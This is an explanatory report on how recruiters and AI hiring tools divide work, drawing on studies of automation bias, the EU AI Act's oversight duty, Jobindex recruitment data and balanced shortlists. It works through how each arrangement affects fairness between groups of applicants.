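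Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters from a freelancing website. Each assessed 44 applications and decided whom to interview for a software job based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so the right answers were known. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to 20 dollars for accuracy. Each was randomly assigned a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. They knew which kind they had, and practised on 12 applications with feedback before the 32 that counted.

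On average, recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85% AI, followed the recommendations less often and made better assessments. The difference in quality was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that also reflected recruiters' confidence, but not when Dell'Acqua counted only whether decisions were right or wrong. Part of these recruiters' advantage may therefore be that they were better at judging when to be unsure.

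A popular book quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) overstates the result. It says recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all", but in the experiment, recruiters with either AI did better on average than those without one.

Dell'Acqua measured accuracy, not differences between groups, but the same inattention could leave a tool's bias uncorrected. Suppose five sixths of the insurer's applicants are from group A and one sixth from group B, and the tool is wrong about 3% of group A and 15% of group B. It is right 95% of the time overall. A recruiter who knows only that figure has little reason to check its recommendations, although the tool's error rate is five times as high for group B.

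### Experience as a protection

None of these experiments shows that experienced recruiters protect applicants from a biased tool. Peng and colleagues collected no personal information about their crowd workers. Only about 4% of the Joint Research Centre's professionals had less than a year of experience, too few for a reliable comparison with the 44% who had more than five years. Wilson and colleagues found that experience of hiring or managing people made no detectable difference, but their participants most often reported having only a little, so the result is almost no evidence about full-time recruiters.

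Dell'Acqua compared recruiters by self-reported experience. The more experienced recruiters were more accurate than the others when the AI was 75% accurate, but less accurate when it was 85% accurate or perfect, because they were more willing to rely on their own judgement. The most experienced IT workers in Allen and Choudhury's study were similarly reluctant to accept good suggestions.

In the formula, experience seems to lower r. A lower r makes the final gap smaller only if experienced recruiters are less biased than the tool or good at spotting its unfair decisions, and no experiment here measured either.

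### The oversight duty in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies on human review to limit the risks of high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment. Article 14 requires the company that develops a system (the provider) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the employer that uses it (the deployer) to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. The oversight duty now applies to hiring systems from 2 December 2027.

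Article 14 also requires providers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least should not fall on providers alone. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the employer controls how many applications a recruiter has to review in an hour, how well she is trained and whether anyone asks her to justify her decisions.

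They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one despite an explicit warning, which gives some reason to doubt that a notice would work. The test was limited because the warning was about discrimination, not automation bias, and people paid little attention to either AI.

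General warnings could also do harm. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that reviewers will overcorrect and discount sound recommendations. If the tool is fairer than the reviewer, as it could be after the technical corrections described earlier, more scepticism from the reviewer will make the outcome less fair. In interviews after the experiment, professionals asked for guidance on when to override an AI. They also said they represented their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, so a reviewer may not correct a bias that suits the company.

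Enforcement is difficult too, because proving that automation bias distorted a decision requires knowing what the right decision was, and nobody knows that for a rejected applicant. Comparing groups is more practical. An employer that stores every recommendation and final decision can calculate the gap between groups before and after review, and see how often reviewers override the tool in each group. EDPS (2025), guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, defines oversight as effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. For the insurer, the gap would be 20 points before review and 18.5 after, which is hard to call effective.

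Such records can't show how reviewers would have decided without the tool, because the reviewers had already seen its recommendation. To find that out, the insurer would have to let reviewers assess a random sample of applications before showing them the tool's recommendations.

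## Which division of work between recruiters and tools gives the least biased shortlist?

Recruiters can review a tool's finished list, search for candidates themselves, score applicants before seeing the tool's scores, or overrule the tool only under set conditions. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports the largest comparison from a working recruitment business. It studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Shortlists there were most even between women and men when recruiters used both the tool and their own searches, but most of that advantage may come from the kinds of jobs for which recruiters chose to use the tool.

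### Three ways of finding candidates at Jobindex

Jobindex also works as a recruitment agency. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact 15 to 25 suitable people about each vacancy. Since 2023, they have started with a list of 100 candidates recommended by a model. The model compares the text of the advertisement with that of each CV, and Jobindex trained it on candidates' replies to earlier messages from recruiters. A recruiter can pick people from this list or skip it, and then search the database with keywords and filters. The search results hide candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender.

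Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters consulted the recommendations for 37,070 of them and skipped the recommendations for 21,695. The researchers calculated a monthly impact ratio for women by dividing the number of women contacted by the number with an available CV, then dividing the result by the same figure for men. They inferred gender from first names where candidates had not stated it. The table shows averages over the 27 months, including ratios for candidates whose entry a recruiter saw and for those whose CV a recruiter opened.

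| | Recommendations skipped | Consulted: chosen from the AI's list | Consulted: found by own search afterwards | Consulted: both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 0.687 | 0.650 | 0.754 | 0.734 |
| Opened | 0.693 | 0.743 | 0.792 | 0.783 |
| Contacted | 0.813 | 0.791 | 0.876 | 0.854 |

To judge the AI alone, Kaya and Bogers calculated what the ratio would have been if Jobindex had automatically contacted the model's top candidates for each job, in the same number as the recruiters actually contacted. The result was 0.699. They conclude that recruiters are fairer than the AI, that closer scrutiny of candidates makes the result fairer, and that combining the two is "more than the sum of its parts". They think seeing the recommendations improved the recruiters' later searches.

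The first conclusion has the best support, because it also holds within the same jobs. Where recruiters consulted the list, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, and the people recruiters chose from it had a ratio of 0.791. The recruiters removed part of the imbalance even though the screen didn't show them who was a woman. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have aimed for diversity, consciously or not. Recruiters may also have judged the CVs better than the model, which may have learned biases from when recruiters still saw names and photos.

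More even lists had no visible downside. The share of contacted candidates who replied positively was very slightly higher for jobs with higher ratios. Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired, so the study can't show whether the difference lasted beyond the first message.

### Which jobs the recruiters chose

The difference between recruiters who consulted the AI (0.854) and those who skipped it (0.813) is harder to interpret. It is 0.041, but the paper's text gives 0.063, which is the difference between 0.813 and the 0.876 for later searches. Recruiters also decided for each job whether to look at the recommendations, often because of the job's industry or how difficult it seemed, so the comparison was not randomized.

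The choice of jobs matters because the ratio compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, not with those qualified for the job. Suppose the database holds 1,000 women, of whom 800 are nurses and 200 electricians, and 1,000 men, of whom 200 are nurses and 800 electricians. For every vacancy, recruiters contact 5% of the qualified people, regardless of sex. If they consult the AI for five nursing jobs and six electrical ones, they contact 260 women and 290 men, a ratio of 0.90. If they work without it on five nursing jobs and seven electrical ones, they contact 270 women and 330 men, a ratio of 0.82. The gap between these ratios comes from one extra electrical job, and it is larger than the gap at Jobindex.

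The model's recommendations can be used to check for this, because the model produced a list for every job, including those where the recruiter did not consult it. Its top candidates had a ratio of 0.699 across all jobs and 0.710 in the jobs where recruiters consulted the list. If each job counts equally, the ratio in the other jobs must have been about 0.68.

| | AI consulted | AI skipped |
|---|---|---|
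| AI's top candidates | 0.710 | about 0.68 |
| Candidates contacted | 0.854 | 0.813 |
| Second row divided by first | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The recruiters' ratio was about 20% higher than the model's in both kinds of job, whether or not they had looked at its list. This rough calculation assumes that the mix of jobs affects recruiters and the model in the same proportion. But it suggests that the mix of jobs, not the recommendations, explains most of the 0.041.

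The 0.876 for later searches is also a poor guide to what an employer could achieve, since recruiters reached it only after contacting other people from the AI's more male list. Taking those people first can make the later search look fairer. Suppose 30 men and 20 women in a database with equal numbers of each sex are suitable for a job. If a recruiter picks from them at random, the expected ratio is 20/30, or 0.67. If she first takes ten men and four women from the AI's list, 20 men and 16 women remain, and the expected ratio rises to 0.80 even though she still picks at random.

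Kaya and Bogers also found that the ratios rose over the 27 months when recruiters consulted the AI, and suggest that recruiters were learning to work with it. But the ratio for the model's top candidates also rose, although Jobindex never retrained the model. The researchers suggest that the model's ratio rose because of a change in who had a CV in the database. That change could explain both increases.

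The mix of jobs probably doesn't explain why women were contacted less than men overall. When Kaya and Bogers compared people within the same job category, women were contacted at a lower rate than men in 74 of 87 categories. The ratio of women's contact rate to men's was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where most of the CVs are women's, but 1.39 for executives and board members. Differences between individual recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation between jobs, so changing who did the search would have made little difference.

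### When recruiters narrow a fair list

Recruiters at one of Sweden's largest food retailers made a hiring tool's list of candidates less equal. The sociologist Moa Bursell describes her study of the company in Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*. The retailer ran an automated hiring process alongside its traditional one, mostly for checkout and warehouse jobs. Applicants answered questions about the job's requirements and took a personality test, and some also took a problem-solving test. An algorithm then calculated how well they matched the job and gave managers a list of qualified people.

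Applicants with non-European-sounding names did no worse on the tests and made up a proportionate share of the algorithm's list, but the recruiters then rejected a disproportionate number of them. The recruiters invited women in proportion to their share of the list. The result was more diverse when recruiters controlled the whole process than when they chose from the algorithm's list.

The study didn't measure motives, so it can't explain this result. Bursell suggests that recruiters who run the process themselves may create diversity in their own way, even if that way is not the most meritocratic. The interview gives no figures and doesn't say how the company divided applicants between the two processes, so the two groups of applicants may also have differed. Still, the case shows that an employer can end up with less diversity than before even when a tool produces a proportionate list.

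One likely reason for the contrast with Jobindex is that recruiters there couldn't see names. In the randomised experiment by Avery and colleagues, technology workers assessed applicants for a web developer's job, and the results support this explanation. The table shows the average ratings out of 100.

| What evaluators saw | Men's rating minus women's |
|---|---|
| Application with name | 2.9 |
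| Application with name and AI score | 1.1 (not significant) |
| Application without name | 0.2 (not significant) |

The evidence is stronger for hiding names than for adding an AI score. Hiding names significantly reduced women's disadvantage in the average rating. The score's effect on the average gap could be due to chance (p = 0.22), though it clearly helped women near the top of the ratings, where employers choose candidates. The score also helped women most when evaluators were most prejudiced. Without it, evaluators who believed that men are better web developers rated women 5.6 points lower than men, but with it they rated women and men about the same.

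Only 8% of ratings were within 5 points of the AI's score, so the evaluators weren't simply copying it. The AI gave women and men about equal scores, so the experiment doesn't show how a biased score would affect the evaluators' ratings.

### Managers who overrule a test

If recruiters sometimes make a fair shortlist biased, an employer might limit their power to change it. The main evidence for this approach comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), which studied 15 firms hiring for one type of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. HR managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. Employees hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired before.

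Hoffman and his co-authors then measured how often each of 445 managers made exceptions. They counted every case in which a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better colour rating, and divided the total by the largest number possible in that pool. Suppose four green, three yellow and three red applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. The three remaining greens lose out to the yellow, so there are three exceptions. Hiring two reds would have produced the maximum of 14, because each red would have been hired over seven applicants with better ratings. The exception rate is therefore 3/14, or 21%, close to the average of 22% in the data.

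Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, with job durations about 6% shorter for each standard deviation increase in the exception rate. Some applicants were passed over in favour of someone with a red score but hired in a later month. They stayed 12 to 14% longer than the red-scored applicants chosen before them. In the firms with data on output per hour, there was no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays to get faster workers.

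Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and not only because they know something the test missed. The researchers could not assign exceptions at random. They also could not see job offers, so a yellow-rated applicant hired after every higher-rated green applicant had declined would look like an exception. They allowed for differences between locations, labour markets and applicant pools, which makes declined offers less likely to explain the whole result.

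In that study, "biased" covers any preference that doesn't serve the firm, including a liking for people with the same hobbies, and the main results don't compare races or sexes. Allowing fewer exceptions could narrow or widen a gap between groups, depending on who benefits from the exceptions. Suppose the insurer hires 100 people, and 30% of those it hires by following the test are from group B. If managers fill 20 of the places with exceptions, half of them from group B, the total from group B is 24 + 10, or 34. If only two of the 20 are from group B, the total is 26. Banning exceptions would make the total 30, which is lower than in the first case and higher than in the second, even if every exception was a worse hire.

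The results from Jobindex and from these firms are compatible because they measure different outcomes. The Danish recruiters' changes made the list more even, but nobody knows how the candidates would have performed. The managers' exceptions led to shorter employment, but nobody knows how they affected the balance between groups.

### Lists with equal numbers of men and women

An employer can also let people make the final choice but control which candidates they choose from. In *What You See Is What You Get?* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), more than 4,900 online participants each saw eight similar profiles for one of 14 occupations and ranked the best four to recommend to a friend. The researchers assigned the names and pronouns at random, so any consistent preference for one sex came from the participants.

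When the list had four women and four men, participants showed no significant gender preference in ten occupations, including plumbing and software engineering, where few workers are women. The preference remained in the other four occupations.

| Occupation | Women's share of those chosen from a balanced list |
|---|---|
| Obstetrician-gynaecologist | 60% |
| Nanny | 58% |
| Urologist | 47% |
| Dermatologist | 45% |

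Changing the list so that a quarter or three quarters of the candidates were women did not remove the preference for female nannies and obstetrician-gynaecologists, which came mainly from female participants. The preferences were weaker or absent in participants' first choices, and appeared mostly when they had to fill all four places.

Recommending a doctor to a friend is more like choosing your own doctor than hiring one, and many participants explained that a friend would prefer a woman for this kind of care. The four exceptions may therefore be weak evidence about employers. The ten neutral results are also limited evidence, because the participants were not recruiters and the profiles were designed to be equally good. In a real pool with few women, an employer that wants a balanced list has to go further down the ranking for women than for men.

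*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) shows that this can undo much of the effect, even if the hiring manager is unbiased. Suppose the insurer has 70 male and 30 female applicants who are equally able on average. The tool shortlists the ten best men and the ten best women, and the manager hires five people. If she uses the same criteria as the tool, she hires the five best of the 100 applicants, of whom 30% are women on average. These five would have been shortlisted anyway, so the balancing achieves nothing. If her criteria are unrelated to the tool's, the men and women on the list look equally good to her, and on average half of her hires are women. In general, the more the manager agrees with the tool, the less balancing the shortlist affects who is hired.

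To estimate the effect in practice, the researchers used records of 799,000 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies. They trained one model to imitate the companies' screeners and another to imitate the hiring managers, and the average correlation between the two models' scores was 0.43. They then simulated balanced shortlists for jobs where women were the minority.

| | Women among applicants | On the balanced shortlist | Among finalists |
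|---|---|---|---|
| All such jobs | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical jobs | 23% | 50% | 36% |

The managers in this simulation treat both sexes alike, yet women's share still falls from 50% to 41%, which might lead an employer to suspect the managers of discrimination. Shortlists that only matched women's share of the applicants slightly reduced the number of women, because the companies' screeners had already been shortlisting women at a higher rate than men.

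Parasurama and Ipeirotis recommend tools that measure something the manager doesn't, for example by predicting job performance instead of copying her past decisions. Their theory also predicts better hires, because two different measures give the employer more information than two similar ones. In further simulations, they shortlisted men and women whom the manager would see as similar. This led to the most women among those hired, with little loss of quality. However, the simulated managers could not react to the policy, and real managers might resent it or doubt the women it shortlisted.

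A balanced shortlist can still be biased. In the example with 100 applicants, the tool shortlists 33% of the women and 14% of the men, which gives men an impact ratio of 0.43. To produce this balance, the tool needs a lower cut-off for women, which carries legal risk in the United States.

### Who judges first, and how the judgements are combined

In the studies of Jobindex, the Swedish retailer and the web developer's job, people had access to the tool's output when they made their choice. None of these studies compared this with having the recruiter judge first. Judging first would probably keep the recruiter's opinion more independent, since the screeners in Cowgill's experiment agreed with the model far more often once they had seen its choice. The employer would still need a rule for cases where the recruiter and the tool disagree.

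That rule can matter more than the order. Suppose the insurer's tool recommends 50% of group A and 30% of group B, while a recruiter working alone would advance 45% and 40%. Suppose also that the two decide independently within each group.

| Who advances | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the tool recommends | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Everyone the recruiter chooses | 45% | 40% | 0.89 |
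| Anyone chosen by either | 72.5% | 58% | 0.80 |
| Only people chosen by both | 22.5% | 12% | 0.53 |

Requiring the recruiter and the tool to agree produces a lower ratio than either produces alone, because members of group B have to pass two biased screens. Letting either one advance an applicant, as in Cowgill's experiment, lowers the ratio less but leaves far more people to interview.

#### A fixed formula

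The insurer could instead have the recruiter and the tool score everyone separately and average the scores. This prevents the recruiter from following the tool or making exceptions for people she likes. But averaging removes random errors, not shared bias. If both scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the gap in the combined score, again in standard deviations, is

combined gap = (tool's gap + recruiter's gap) / √(2 + 2ρ)

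where ρ is the correlation between the scores within a group. Suppose the groups are equally able, both scores put group B 0.3 standard deviations lower, and ρ is 0.43, the correlation that Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated. The combined gap is 0.35, larger than either gap alone. At a cut-off that passes 10% of group A, the impact ratio falls from 0.57 to 0.51. If the recruiter instead favours group B by 0.1, the combined gap is only 0.12 and the ratio is 0.81. A formula therefore works best when the two biases go in opposite directions, which the employer can check by comparing each set of scores between groups before combining them.

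A formula could give the recruiter no weight at all. Avery and her co-authors calculated what would have happened if the AI's scores alone had decided. Among applicants rated between the 75th and 90th percentiles, women's share would have been about the same as when evaluators used the scores. Just below that range, human involvement raised women's share. With a tool that treats the sexes equally, removing the person would have helped women little.

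#### Overrides with written reasons

An employer that wants to keep some discretion can require a written reason each time a recruiter overrides the tool. Writing takes time, so recruiters would probably override the tool less often, and the final shortlist would be closer to the tool's. This reduces bias if it mainly stops overrides based on a vague preference, but increases it if the tool is more biased than the recruiters and they stop correcting it to save effort. A recruiter can also write "poor cultural fit" about anyone, so someone has to read the reasons and compare how often overrides help or hurt each group.

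Hoffman and colleagues also suggest restricting the managers who make the most exceptions, giving managers more information about how their hires turned out, or tying their pay more closely to performance. They cite theoretical work by Alex Frankel in which capping the number of exceptions can be the best policy. These proposals are meant to produce better hires, so an employer that also wants more equal results would have to track each group's results separately.

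#### Effects on who applies

The division of work can also change who applies. In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, Rau and Rilke (2026) asked participants in an online experiment whether they would apply for a competitive job if they were evaluated by a person, a language model or either of two combinations of them. Involving a language model reduced applications, especially among women, even when a person took part in the evaluation. Avery and her co-authors found the opposite for women in a field experiment where applicants for a real job learned that AI would assess them. The two studies differ in the type of AI and in what was at stake, so an employer can't assume that adding a recruiter will reassure the applicants it wants to attract.
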